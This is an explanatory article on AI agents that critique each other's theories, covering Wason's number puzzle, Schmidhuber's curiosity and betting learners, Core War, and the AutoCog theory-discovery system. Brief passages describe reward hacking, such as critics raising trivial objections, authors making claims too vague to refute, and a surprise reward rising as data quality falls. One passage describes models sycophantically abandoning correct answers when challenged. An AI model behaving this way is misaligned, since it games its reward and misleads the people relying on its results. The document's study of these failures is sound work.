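# AI agents that challenge each other's theories: designs, dynamics and reliability

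## Background: how one agent's challenge can improve another's theory

In some AI systems, several agents work on the same question and look for faults in one another's claims. An *author* proposes a solution, a prediction or a theory, and a *critic* looks for a case in which it fails. Designers hope that the surviving claims will contain fewer errors, and that the agents will learn something about the world that none of them knew at the start. A system can achieve one of these goals without the other. For example, if a critic removes every false claim, the system is still left with only the true claims that an author thought of.

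A number puzzle from psychology is a simple example of the mechanism. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. They had to discover the rule by writing down more sets of three numbers, and after each one he told them only whether it conformed. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students were right the first time they announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up by two. A student can easily get stuck on that guess, because sets like 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24 all conform, and each one makes the guess look better.

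The work can be split between two agents, an author and a critic. The author proposes "numbers that go up by two". The critic tries 1, 2, 10, which breaks that rule, instead of adding another example that fits it. The experimenter answers that this set also conforms to the true rule. Both agents now know that the author's rule is too narrow, so the author proposes a wider one, such as "any rising numbers", which the critic can challenge in turn. The loop has four steps: propose, challenge, settle and update.

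### What each step needs

A proposal has to rule something out to be testable. "Numbers that go up by two" rules out 1, 2, 10, whereas "the numbers are related somehow" rules out nothing. AI agents often leave their claims implicit, so designers sometimes add a step that makes the agents state them. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent must predict what a change to a user's system will accomplish before making it, which gives the later criticism a specific claim to address.

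A challenge has to be a test that could refute the claim, and which tests can do so depends on how the claim is wrong. The psychologists Klayman and Ha worked this out in 1987, and *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the cases. If the author's rule is "up by two" and the truth is "rising numbers", the rule is too narrow, and only a set that breaks it but conforms to the true rule can refute it. If the author says "rising numbers" and the truth is "up by two", the rule is too broad, and it can be refuted by a set such as 1, 2, 10, which fits it but does not conform to the true rule. Where the two rules partly overlap, as "all even" and "rising" do, either kind of test can work. A critic that tries only sets the author expects to fail will therefore never refute a rule that is too broad. A "no" also fails to challenge a rule that already implied it. Wason pointed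 out that 6, 4, 2 does not conform, but "up by two" already ruled it out.

Settling a challenge requires a source of answers that does not depend on what the author or the critic wants to hear. In the number puzzle, the experimenter provides the answers because he knows the rule.

People are surprisingly bad at updating a theory after a counterexample. When Wason's students were told their rule was wrong, more than half the time they wrote down another set of numbers that fitted it. Three of them announced the same rule again in different words. A counterexample shows that a rule is wrong, but whoever proposed the rule still has to invent a new one.

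How much a counterexample helps depends partly on design. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), a learner proposes a regular expression, which is a formula describing a set of text strings, and a teacher compares it with the target set. If the two differ, the teacher returns strings that the formula wrongly excludes and strings that it wrongly includes, so the learner can tell whether the formula is too narrow, too broad or both. The teacher can also return a *clustered* counterexample, a single pattern that stands for many similar strings, which requires the learner to fix a whole group of errors instead of just one string.

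### Human precedents

The philosopher Karl Popper turned this loop into a general account of science. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he described theories as "conjectures boldly put forward for trial", which observation serves to eliminate. His model was Einstein's prediction that starlight bends near the sun, which the eclipse of 1919 could have refuted. One genuine counterexample refutes a universal law, which no number of favourable cases can prove. Popper also insisted that the parties agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that refutation is messier in practice. Hilary Putnam objected that a failed prediction may be the fault of an auxiliary assumption rather than the theory. Popper himself compared the acceptance of a test result to a jury's verdict, which people reach by agreement and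 may later overturn. In his schema, a problem leads to a tentative theory, and criticism then eliminates errors and raises a new problem.

Scientists who openly disagree have also tested their theories together, a practice called *adversarial collaboration*. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people work harder for goals they helped to set, and in 1988 they designed joint experiments with Edwin Locke as mediator. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from SIOP, a society of organizational psychologists, recounts that they found differences in procedure that their published articles had never mentioned, such as friendly instructions in Latham's studies and curt ones in Erez's. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) examined a dispute about why people estimate that more women of a certain description are "bank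 tellers and active feminists" than are bank tellers. Hertwig attributed the error to the ambiguity of "and", while Kahneman attributed it to reasoning by stereotype. They ran three experiments with Mellers as arbiter. Unambiguous wording removed the error only in the experiment without filler questions, a result that none of the three researchers had expected. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed at the end, though each conceded limits to his claim.

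Under their protocol, each side names in advance results that would change its mind, and the arbiter writes the predictions down because people misremember what they expected. This turns Popper's demand into a procedure. The dispute progressed only later, when a 2021 replication found no support for the ambiguity explanation, according to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

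### Agents, world models and rewards

A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it write answers, arguments and computer code. An *agent* is a language model together with software that lets it act. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), which studies an agent playing unfamiliar games without instructions, describes the model as providing general abilities to interpret images, write programs and plan, and the surrounding software, or *harness*, as controlling what the model observes, which tools it has and what it remembers.

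An agent in an unfamiliar place needs a *world model*, an internal or written account of how its environment works, to predict what will happen. In *Schema* (2026), the world model is a program. The agent uses the program to plan how to reach a situation that tests a suspected mechanism, compares the outcome with the prediction, and corrects the program. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, known independently of what any agent or judge says. In the number puzzle, the ground truth is the experimenter's hidden rule. For most open questions in science, no ground truth is available.

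In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a rule gives each attempt a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model's *weights*, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *self-play*, the opponent is the model itself or one of its earlier versions, so the opponent gets stronger as the model does. Chess and Go programs improved this way. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who first proposed having AI models debate before a judge, compares debate to self-play.

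Rewards between an author and a critic often form a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, if the critic gets +1 for a successful refutation, the author gets -1. The rewards can add up to any other fixed total with the same effect, because adding a constant to a player's reward doesn't change which moves that player prefers. This design is appealing because the two agents have nothing to gain by colluding. But it rewards winning, which matches being right only to the extent that the method of settling disputes is reliable.

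An unreliable reward signal leads to *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises without any improvement on the intended task. For example, a critic that earns a point for every objection can raise many trivial ones, and an author that loses a point for every refutation can make its claims too vague to refute, which Popper called "a typical soothsayer's trick."

### Telling, rewarding and training a critic

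Many systems described as adversarial use no reward. Their critics are language models prompted to criticise. *URSA* (2025), a general research agent, prompts models to act as a hypothesis generator, a critic that looks for flaws and a "competitor" that argues for a different approach. The three exchange text until they reach a maximum number of rounds. The critic in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) is prompted to find where the current model of the human behaviour under study fails, and is forbidden to propose a new one. It suggests statistics that might reveal such failures. To test each criticism, the software computes the statistic on both the real responses and data simulated from the model, and it keeps only the significant discrepancies.

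Instruction alone can improve a model's results a fair amount. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven model set-ups on a version of the number puzzle, with up to 45 rounds per game and one model playing both author and critic. Without further instruction, the models mostly tested sets that fitted their own guess. They were then given two instructions taken from studies of people. Under "Think-in-Opposites", the model takes one property of its last set and builds a new set with the opposite property. Under "Dual-Goal", it looks for both the hidden rule and its complement, so that a set that breaks the hidden rule is evidence about the other. Among the six set-ups in which the model writes out its reasoning first, average success rose from 42% to about 56%. Among the five without such reasoning, average success rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites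 but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. So an instruction to seek refutation helps a model that can work out what would refute its guess, but it may hinder one that cannot.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found a similar spread among twelve models without any such instruction. Their version uses words instead of numbers. Given a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a *tarsius glis*, the model must find out that the category is "animal" and not, say, "vertebrate". The best model solved 75% of 100 games, and 27% of its tests were examples that fitted its current guess. The models without extended reasoning solved at most 41%, and 66 to 82% of their tests were of this confirming kind. Across all twelve, models that ran more confirming tests tended to solve fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78). This is limited support for refutation in general, because the games deliberately start from a narrow category to make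 confirming tests uninformative. Reasoning ability also matters in its own right. Jhaveri and colleagues found that switching on reasoning raised success without making the models test their guesses any harder.

A model that criticises its own answer might raise only the doubts it is likely to dispel. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* addresses this by making the model list all its doubts before it runs any checks, much as the psychologists' arbiter wrote down predictions before the data came in. Giving the criticism to a separate agent is a further safeguard, because that agent isn't defending its own guess.

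Rewarding a critic means scoring it by what happens to its objections. The score doesn't have to change the model's weights. The harness can use it to choose among several attempts, or show it to the agent before the next round. If the weights stay the same, showing the score changes the agent's behavior only while the score is in its context.

Training changes a model's weights, so the habit of looking for counterexamples persists without the prompt. This training does not require a reward for criticism. Jhaveri and colleagues recorded how models behaved under the two instructions and trained models to imitate the recordings. The trained models did better without being told to look for counterexamples, and the improvement carried over to the Blicket test, a puzzle about which objects set off a machine, and to correcting their own mistakes in mathematics. When a system with a critic outperforms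 one without, the gain may therefore come from a sentence in a prompt, selection by score or new weights, and the model itself has learned something only in the last case.

### What can settle a dispute

In the number puzzle, someone already knows the answer, so it is easy to overlook the hardest part of the problem, which is checking a theory when nobody does. In those cases, designers have to find a substitute for that person's knowledge.

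When agents test their theories by experiment, the result doesn't depend on how persuasively they argue. It can still mislead if the data are noisy or the candidate theories are badly made. Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, gave language-model agents three rival theories of how people sort things into categories. The agents proposed experiments, the system ran the one it expected to be most informative, and simulated participants, built on one of the theories, supplied the data. Without noise, the system always identified the right theory. Once more than a tenth of the responses were random, it could no longer recover one of the three, the theory that people learn a simple rule and memorise the exceptions. The researchers suspect that the component that wrote the candidate models favoured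 the other two kinds, in which case the failure came as much from the proposed models as from the experiments.

A computer can settle some disagreements between agents by verifying the result, as with a proof in a formal language or a program that has to pass tests. This kind of check takes little effort and is hard to dispute, but many questions don't have answers that a computer can verify.

A human or machine judge can rule on anything the agents can put into words. This makes judges attractive for questions beyond their knowledge, but it also means that persuasive agents can sway the verdict. Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that something as irrelevant as which side spoke last can affect the outcome.

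Agents can also work without an outside party, exchanging and revising answers until they agree or take a vote. The literature often calls this "multi-agent debate", but *multi-agent discussion* is more accurate because there is usually no judge and no reward for refutation. Agreement is weak evidence when the agents are copies of one model with the same blind spots, and weaker still when they concede too easily. Julian Michael of New York University told Quanta Magazine that a model will apologise and abandon a correct answer if someone says it is wrong.

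In community review, many agents judge a claim over a longer time than in the other arrangements. Agents publish results, others review or build on them, and the claim gains or loses credibility as reviews and later results accumulate. This arrangement resembles human science the most, and it depends the most on reviewers making different mistakes from the agents whose work they review.

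## Agents rewarded for surprising or beating each other

The most direct way to reward a critic is to base its reward on the mistakes of the model it criticizes. In *Unsupervised Minimax* (2019), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a system he designed on this principle in 1990. It has two neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting their weights. One, the *world model*, predicts how the environment will respond to the system's actions. The other, the *controller*, chooses those actions and acts as the critic, so it receives more reward the worse the predictions are. The environment's response to each action shows how accurate the prediction was.

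### A controller that earns the model's errors

On each turn the controller outputs an action x, the environment returns an observation y, and the world model M predicts M(x). The prediction error is

E = (y − M(x))²

Training adjusts the world model to make E smaller and the controller to make the same E larger. This makes it a zero-sum game.

Suppose a robot has never pressed a certain light switch, and its world model puts the chance that the lamp will come on at 0.5. The controller presses the switch and the lamp comes on, which counts as 1. The error is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and the controller receives that as its reward. After a few presses the model predicts 1, the error falls to zero, and pressing the switch no longer earns a reward. To earn more, the controller has to find something else that the model cannot yet predict. The robot's world model now covers the switch, even though nobody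 told the robot to learn about switches.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, argues that *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), a well-known method for generating images, follow the same scheme. The controller produces a single output, such as an image, without observing anything first. The environment returns 1 if the image belongs to a given collection of real images and 0 if it doesn't. The world model predicts that result, and the controller is rewarded for the model's error, so it learns to make fakes that the model predicts are real. In a fixed share of trials, the system substitutes a real image so that the model receives both kinds. GANs can produce very realistic images, but the controller is rewarded for matching a collection that people chose, and a realistic image isn't evidence that what it shows exists.

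The 1990 design fails when outcomes are random. This doesn't happen in a GAN, because the same image always gets the same label. If the robot tosses a fair coin instead of pressing a switch, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. The controller is rewarded for this error, so it can get 0.25 per toss forever, but it gets nothing for outcomes the model has learned to predict. Schmidhuber's example is an agent stuck in front of a television showing white noise, and researchers now call this the *noisy TV problem*. It also arises when outcomes follow a pattern that the model is too weak to learn.

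### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Schmidhuber's repair, from 1991, was to reward the controller for the world model's improvement:

reward = error before learning − error after learning

Once the model has settled on 0.5 for the coin, more tosses don't improve it, so the reward is zero. The light switch produces a reward only while the model is learning about it. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a world with red boxes, which each hold a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes, which hold noise. A controller rewarded for the model's errors can keep opening blue boxes indefinitely, while one rewarded for the model's improvement only has to learn to open the next red box.

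Improvement is harder to measure than error, because the old and new models must predict the same data. Testing both on everything the agent has observed would be fair but slow. One of the 1991 programs used a shortcut, an extra network that learned to predict how much the world model's output would change through learning. Noise pushes the model's predictions up and down, but these changes cancel out over time, so the extra network can learn to expect no net change from noise. A version from 1995 rewarded the change in the model's probabilities, a quantity called *information gain* that scientists also use to choose experiments.

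### Two learners that bet on an experiment

In the designs of 1990 and 1991 only the world model makes predictions. In 1997 Schmidhuber gave that ability to both sides. His "left brain" and "right brain" are two learners of the same kind, and each can act as author and as critic. A round goes as follows:

1. The two learners jointly compose an experiment. This is a program that specifies which actions to carry out and how to compute a result, such as yes or no, from what happens.
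2. Before the program runs, a learner can bet on the result.
3. The other learner can accept the bet by predicting a different result, or it can refuse.
4. If it accepts, the system runs the experiment.
5. The learner that was wrong pays the stake to the learner that was right, and both learn from the outcome.

The 1997 learners could design an experiment about a single abstract fact, whereas the 1990 controller's questions always covered every detail of the next observation, such as all the pixels of an image. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) gives an example of such an experiment: if we run this program until it halts, will storage cell number 15 contain the value 5? An agent may be able to answer this kind of question even when most of what it observes is unpredictable.

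Both learners have a reason to bet when each expects to gain. Suppose the stake is 1 at even odds, and one learner gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. The first bets on "yes" and expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The second bets on "no" and expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The payments always add up to zero, but the expected gains add up to 1.2, so at least one learner must be overconfident. When the experiment is run, the learner further from the truth will tend to lose reward.

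If both learners give "yes" a probability of 0.9, whichever took "no" would expect to lose 0.8, so neither takes it. If both say 0.5, neither expects to gain or lose from either side of the bet. Schmidhuber also suggests deducting a small amount from both learners for every step of computation, which turns that zero into a small loss and favours simple experiments. In general, if the learners' probabilities for "yes" are p and q, the one betting on "yes" expects to gain 2p − 1 and the one betting on "no" expects to gain 1 − 2q. Both expect a positive gain only if p is above one half and q is below it.

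The learners' interest moves to new questions as they come to agree on old ones. When they bet on the light switch, the loser learns how it works, and the winner can't earn anything more from it. They may also bet on a coin for a while if each is wrongly confident about it, but neither can win consistently, and they stop once both have learned to say 0.5. To keep earning, the winner has to keep finding new questions that at least one learner thinks it can answer and the other gets wrong.

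If both learners are 90% sure of something false, neither will bet against it, so they never run the experiment that would correct them. Two copies of one model would be especially likely to share a false belief in this way. Even-odds bets also stop too early. If the true frequency of "yes" is 0.9, a learner that started at 0.3 has no reason to bet on "no" after it reaches 0.6, although its estimate is still far too low. Other odds would give the learners a reason to keep betting. For example, if a ticket costs 0.75 and pays 1 when the answer is "yes", a learner with a belief of 0.9 would want to buy it and a learner at 0.6 would want to sell it.

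The early experiments used small artificial worlds. According to Schmidhuber, agents rewarded for improvement or information gain explored better than agents that acted at random. The betting learners went through several stages, reusing simple skills to build more complex ones, and in some tests the bets helped the agent collect ordinary task rewards sooner. Schmidhuber also points out that one can always design an environment where curiosity makes an agent do worse. These results support the claim that such rewards can help an agent learn about an unfamiliar world, but the worlds tested were far simpler than those any scientific question deals with, and random exploration is a weak baseline.

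### Which reward survives noise

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) tested these rewards in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* with a modern *sequence model*, a program that, like a language model, predicts the next item in a sequence. They trained the model on many episodes of random actions and their results, then froze its weights. It could still adapt within an episode because it based each prediction on everything observed so far. A separate program, the *policy*, chose the actions and learned from one of several rewards.

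The *surprise* reward, like the one from 1990, was high when the model had given the observation a low probability. Two other rewards measured learning progress. One was how much better the model would predict an observation after learning from it. The other was how much worse the model's predictions became for the rest of the episode when the observation was hidden from it.

The researchers used three tasks. In the first, the policy chose where to measure an unknown surface, and the measurements were noisy in some squares of a checkerboard and clean in others. The second was Mastermind, a game of guessing a secret code of coloured pegs from feedback on each guess. The third was Alchemy, in which the agent has to discover how potions transform stones. Mastermind and Alchemy each had a noiseless and a noisy version. In noisy Mastermind, one colour was "evil", and the game replaced any peg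 of that colour with a random one before giving feedback.

Without noise, the surprise reward worked well, and in Mastermind it matched training on the task itself. With noise, it did worse than choosing actions at random in all three tasks. On the checkerboard, the policy's surprise reward kept rising during training while the quality of the data it collected kept falling, a clear case of reward hacking. Both learning-progress rewards continued to work well despite the noise.

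The reason is visible in a formula that the researchers proved:

expected surprise = information gained about the world + randomness of the outcome

A fair coin's randomness stays at one bit per toss however much the model learns. The learning-progress rewards have smaller flaws. A model that has just seen a coin land heads can predict that toss better in hindsight, so a reward based on re-predicting an observation overstates what the model learned. The reward based on later observations understates it, because those observations would have taught the model some of the same things anyway. In tasks like these three, where a result doesn't depend on the state left by the previous action, both flaws shrink as data accumulate.

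The limits are stricter in environments that are partly random and where each state depends on the one before. For these environments, Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward computed from a finite number of the frozen model's predictions always equals the information gain. Much laboratory work is like this, since one step changes the sample for the next.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) discusses WorldLLM, an agent that writes hypotheses about its environment and revises them. Rewarding prediction error worked best in WorldLLM, while rewarding learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. A designer therefore has to know how noisy the environment is before choosing between the two rewards.

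Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that most current language-model agents aren't curious in this sense. The agents produce varied ideas and try them, but they have no component that predicts the environment's response, improves with each result, and steers the next action towards what it would learn most from. The paper proposes testing whether an agent keeps what it learned by clearing its context, leaving its long-term store in place, and checking whether its predictions are still as accurate. The frozen model in the noise experiments has no such store, so it loses whatever it worked out about a secret code when the episode ends.

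### Arms races, cycles and stalemates

In the betting game, a learner wins by predicting the world correctly. In many other contests, a player wins by beating its opponent, so it is less obvious what the players are getting better at. They may enter an *arms race*, in which each has to improve because the other did. They may *cycle*, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the one before it and eventually an old strategy comes back. They may also reach a *stalemate*, as two bettors do when they refuse every bet. In other games, a stalemate can take the form of repeated draws or the same few lines of play, which leaves the players unprepared for anyone who plays differently.

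Cycling doesn't require complicated players. Suppose one player chooses a number x and wants the product f = xy to be small, while the other chooses y and wants it to be large. The equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0, where neither can gain by changing its number alone. Now let both learn by the usual method, in which each moves its number a small step, of size h, in the direction that currently helps it most:

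new x = x − hy

new y = y + hx

The squared distance from the equilibrium after the step is (x − hy)² + (y + hx)². The terms −2hxy and +2hxy cancel in the expansion, leaving (1 + h²)(x² + y²). So every step multiplies the distance by the square root of 1 + h², which is more than 1, and the players drift away from the equilibrium as they circle it. With h = 0.1 they go round once in about 63 steps, and after 1,000 steps they are roughly 145 times as far away as at the start. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it.

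Each player always makes the change that looks best against its current opponent. A player can therefore improve steadily against that opponent without getting better overall, and two models trained as debaters face the same risk. One remedy is to make each player face its opponent's past strategies as well as the latest one. Another precaution is to measure progress against opponents that had no part in the training.

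### Programs that fight for a computer's memory

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and the company Sakana AI, used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called *warriors* share one computer memory. A warrior can overwrite any part of that memory, including its opponent's code, and wins if it makes the opponent crash. At each moment the surviving warriors split a fixed amount of reward, so a warrior gains by staying alive and by eliminating others.

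A language model wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them, and the system kept the changes that worked. It also kept warriors with varied behaviour, because a weak warrior may be a step towards a strong one. When the researchers removed this variety, the search did worse.

The first experiment used fixed opponents, with a separate warrior evolved against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human programs, but each beat or tied only 27.9% on average because it had learned to beat one opponent.

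In the main experiment, each round produced a new warrior that had to do well against its predecessors. The researchers repeated this from 96 starting points and tested the new warriors against 317 human-written programs. The share of these programs that a warrior beat or tied rose over the rounds, even when warriors trained only against the previous round's winner. One of the best warriors beat about 80% of them. Training against all previous winners instead of only the latest led to 77% fewer cycles, meaning trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

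Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they could beat, although their code stayed just as different. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The tendency is weak and appears only in averages over many runs.

This is good evidence that a changing set of opponents can produce strategies that work against unfamiliar ones. We can't infer much from it about whether such a contest would produce true theories, because a warrior only has to win and contains no claims that could be true or false. An argument that evolved to defeat every earlier argument might be more accurate, or it might just be harder to answer.

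The contest led to some testable claims about Core War, but people had to work them out by studying the winners afterwards. The researchers found that warriors running many processes at once tend to do best, which makes sense because an opponent has to stop every process. They also fitted a simple statistical model to predict how many human-written programs a warrior would beat or tie, using only the warrior's code. The model accounted for about 46% of the variation.

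### An attacker that designs the defenders' problems

Hill (2025), in *Learning an Adversarial World Model for Automated Curriculum Generation in MARL*, looked at what happens when one side stops learning. Four defenders guard the bottom of a ten-lane grid. An attacker sends units down the lanes and chooses each unit's health, speed, damage and other properties. Stronger units require more energy. The defenders earn a small reward for every step they survive. When they are defeated, they lose one point and the attacker gains one. Both sides learned together for 500 games.

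Hill then trained each side against an opponent that acted at random and never learned. The table gives the share of games in which each of four tactics appeared.

| Tactic | Both sides learning | Learning against a random opponent | Both sides random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders spread across the lanes | 92.6% | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| Defenders gather in one lane | 81.4% | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| Attacker sends units down both edges | 94.0% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
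| Attacker sends one unit right behind another | 98.2% | 21.2% | 6.7% |

Game length may explain part of the attacker's difference. Random defenders lasted only 14 steps on average, compared with 83 when both sides learned, so the attacker had less time to use any tactic. But game length can't explain all of it. When both sides learned, the attacker sent one unit behind another about once every ten steps, and at that rate even a 14-step game would usually include the tactic. The defenders had more time against the random attacker, surviving 216 steps, but still rarely coordinated, presumably because they didn't need to.

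So a learning opponent brought out tactics that a random one did not. Hill doesn't report a match in which both teams of defenders face the same unfamiliar attacker, which would show whether the learning opponent also made them better players. The main result also comes from a single training run. During that run, the defenders' survival time rose overall but with large swings, which Hill interprets as an arms race in which the attacker finds a new trick and the defenders adapt. Players cycling through the same tactics could produce similar swings.

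Hill calls the attacker a world model because it creates situations that exploit the defenders' weaknesses. But its reward never depended on a correct prediction, and it wasn't asked to make any in the study. It may have learned that attacks on both edges tend to win without being able to predict how the defenders will respond. In Schmidhuber's betting game, the attacker would have had to stake its reward on that prediction.

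## Rival theories tested by experiments that separate them

In Schmidhuber's betting game, two learners earn rewards by finding an experiment on which their predictions differ. Language-model agents can do something similar with explanations they write themselves, if each explanation is an *executable theory*, a program that outputs a prediction for any experiment of a given kind. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that works this way. As in an adversarial collaboration between human scientists, two agents defend rival theories of how people make decisions, and each designs experiments to test them. The agents take sides because their prompts tell them to. They receive no reward for winning, and their weights never change.

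### One cycle of AutoCog

The theories concern a choice between two products, A and B. Several experts have rated each product, and the participant sees the ratings and how accurate each expert is. In the simplest version, every rating is 1 or 0. Psychologists have proposed three rules for how people choose:

- *Take-the-best*: find the most accurate expert who rates the two products differently, and choose the one that this expert prefers.
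- *Tallying*: count how many experts prefer each product, ignoring their accuracy, and choose the one with more support.
- *Weighted-additive*: multiply each rating by the expert's accuracy, add up the results for each product, and choose the higher total.

In one test, simulated participants followed the weighted-additive rule, but AutoCog started with only take-the-best and tallying as its *seed theories*. A different agent defended each.

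Each agent first proposes an experiment that should favour its own theory. It chooses the number of experts, their accuracy and the pairs of products to show. It also writes a *metric*, a short program that turns the participants' choices into a single number. In this case, the metric was the percentage of choices that matched take-the-best's prediction on pairs where the two theories disagree. It would be 100% if everyone followed take-the-best without error and 0% if everyone followed tallying.

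Before collecting data, AutoCog simulates both theories on the proposed experiment. It accepts the proposal if the metric would differ significantly between them with 25 participants. An agent can try up to three experiments, with four metrics for each. If every attempt fails, AutoCog runs the last one anyway.

When the simulated participants made their choices, the metric fell between the two predictions, closer to tallying. This can happen because each seed theory correctly predicts the choice for only some pairs. Suppose five experts are accurate 95, 90, 60, 55 and 50% of the time. If the first expert prefers A and the next two prefer B, the weighted-additive totals are 0.95 for A and 1.50 for B, so the participant chooses B, as tallying predicts. If the first two experts prefer A and the other three prefer B, the totals are 1.85 for A and 1.65 for B, so the participant chooses A, as take-the-best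 predicts.

Another language-model agent, the *arbitrator*, defends neither theory. It reads both theories and compares their predictions with the results of every experiment so far, so each theory also has to explain the results of its rival's experiments. It then picks a theory to change and decides whether to rewrite only the program or replace the whole theory. Here the arbitrator concluded that participants were using both the number of experts and their accuracy, and it asked for a new theory. A different agent then proposed replacing take-the-best with the weighted-additive rule.

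The arbitrator has less power than a judge who rules on arguments alone. It can choose which theory to change and suggest a direction, but AutoCog selects the new version by calculation. It simulates each candidate on all the earlier experiments and keeps the one whose metrics come closest to the observed values. A theory has to state a range for each adjustable number, such as how often a person guesses, and the same ranges have to work for every experiment. AutoCog doesn't tune the numbers to individual experiments. It can't check whether a theory's program does what the theory's written description says.

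### Recovering a known theory

Jagadish and colleagues repeated this test with each of the three rules as the hidden truth, using five runs of five cycles for each. They then simulated the resulting theories on 24 pairs of products from an earlier study and compared the share of participants who would choose B under each theory with the share under the true rule. The mean squared difference was 0.013 for AutoCog's final theories and 0.066 for the seed theories. The square roots of these values give typical errors of about 11 and 26 percentage points.

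Each run ended with two theories, and the better one had an average error of only 0.0025. This figure is less useful because the researchers identified the better theory by comparing both with the truth, which is unknown in real research.

People don't follow any rule perfectly, so the researchers also replaced some of the simulated choices with coin flips. The error hardly changed when they replaced half (0.011) and rose to 0.029 when they replaced three-quarters. They also had a language model rate how closely each final theory's mechanism matched the true one, from 0 to 1. The average rating fell from 0.70 without noise to 0.60 with half the choices replaced and 0.53 with three-quarters replaced. When every choice was a coin flip, AutoCog correctly produced theories that amounted to random guessing.

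All three rules appear in the psychological literature, so the language model behind AutoCog, Gemini 3.1 Pro, may have memorized them. To test this, the researchers made simulated participants follow six more unusual strategies. Within five cycles, AutoCog found the exact mechanism for four of them in at least two of three runs. These four strategies were alternating between A and B, repeating the previous choice, choosing at random, and "take-the-worst", which consults the least accurate expert first.

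The other two strategies were harder. In one, participants used only the least accurate expert and guessed if that expert had no preference. In the other, they tended to choose whichever product most of the three standard rules would reject. Jagadish and colleagues gave AutoCog 20 cycles for these and describe the resulting theories as behaving like the true strategies. But the reported errors are 0.141 and 0.214, and predicting 50% for every pair would give an error of at most 0.25. It isn't clear whether the reported errors come from the short runs or the long ones. The data can therefore lead AutoCog to theories its language model would be unlikely to generate, but there is less evidence that this works for the strangest theories.

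### Experiments with people

The researchers next let AutoCog recruit human participants online. It started with take-the-best and the weighted-additive rule and ran five cycles of two experiments, each with 25 participants, for a total of 250 people. The error of the best theory, measured over all ten experiments, fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth.

In the winning theory, people add up weighted ratings, but they don't use the experts' stated accuracy directly as the weight:

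weight = accuracy^γ

The rival theories turned out to be special cases of a single one, in which the exponent γ varies from person to person. If γ is 0, every expert has a weight of 1, which is tallying. If it is 1, the result is the weighted-additive rule. A large exponent leads to the same choices as take-the-best. For example, with γ = 10, experts who are accurate 95, 90 and 60% of the time get weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.006, so the first outweighs the other two combined.

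The tenfold fall in error is partly due to AutoCog revising its theories to fit those same ten studies. A fairer test used human choices from the earlier study, which the run had not used. On that test, the new theory had an error of 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the weighted-additive rule and just under 0.08 for each of the other two. Two earlier projects had found an equivalent theory, but their models appeared after Gemini's training cutoff, so AutoCog probably rediscovered the theory rather than reproducing it from training data.

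A second human run allowed ratings on a scale, such as 4 out of 5. Two theories survived, each with an error of 0.018, compared with 0.138 for the seed theories. One was *diminishing returns*, which holds that an extra point matters less when the rating is already high. The other holds that people only check whether each rating reaches a threshold. The researchers themselves chose diminishing returns, because the threshold theory predicted a nearly even split for 54% of the product pairs, compared with 20% for the other.

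They registered their predictions and planned analysis, then tested diminishing returns on 150 new participants. For each of the three standard rules, 50 people chose between products for which that rule and diminishing returns made opposite predictions. Depending on the rule, 63 to 68% of choices matched diminishing returns.

The other hundred saw products that differed by equal amounts at different points on the scale. For example, four experts might rate product A 1, 4, 2 and 2, and product B 0, 5, 2 and 2. Each product leads by one point with one expert, but A's lead is at the low end, where a point should matter more if returns diminish. People chose the product with the low-end lead 58% of the time.

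The theory also implies that a preference should weaken when every rating goes up by the same amount. The share choosing the preferred product fell only from 77.4% to 74.5%. The drop was significant in the planned one-sided test (p = 0.036), but its two-sided 95% confidence interval includes zero.

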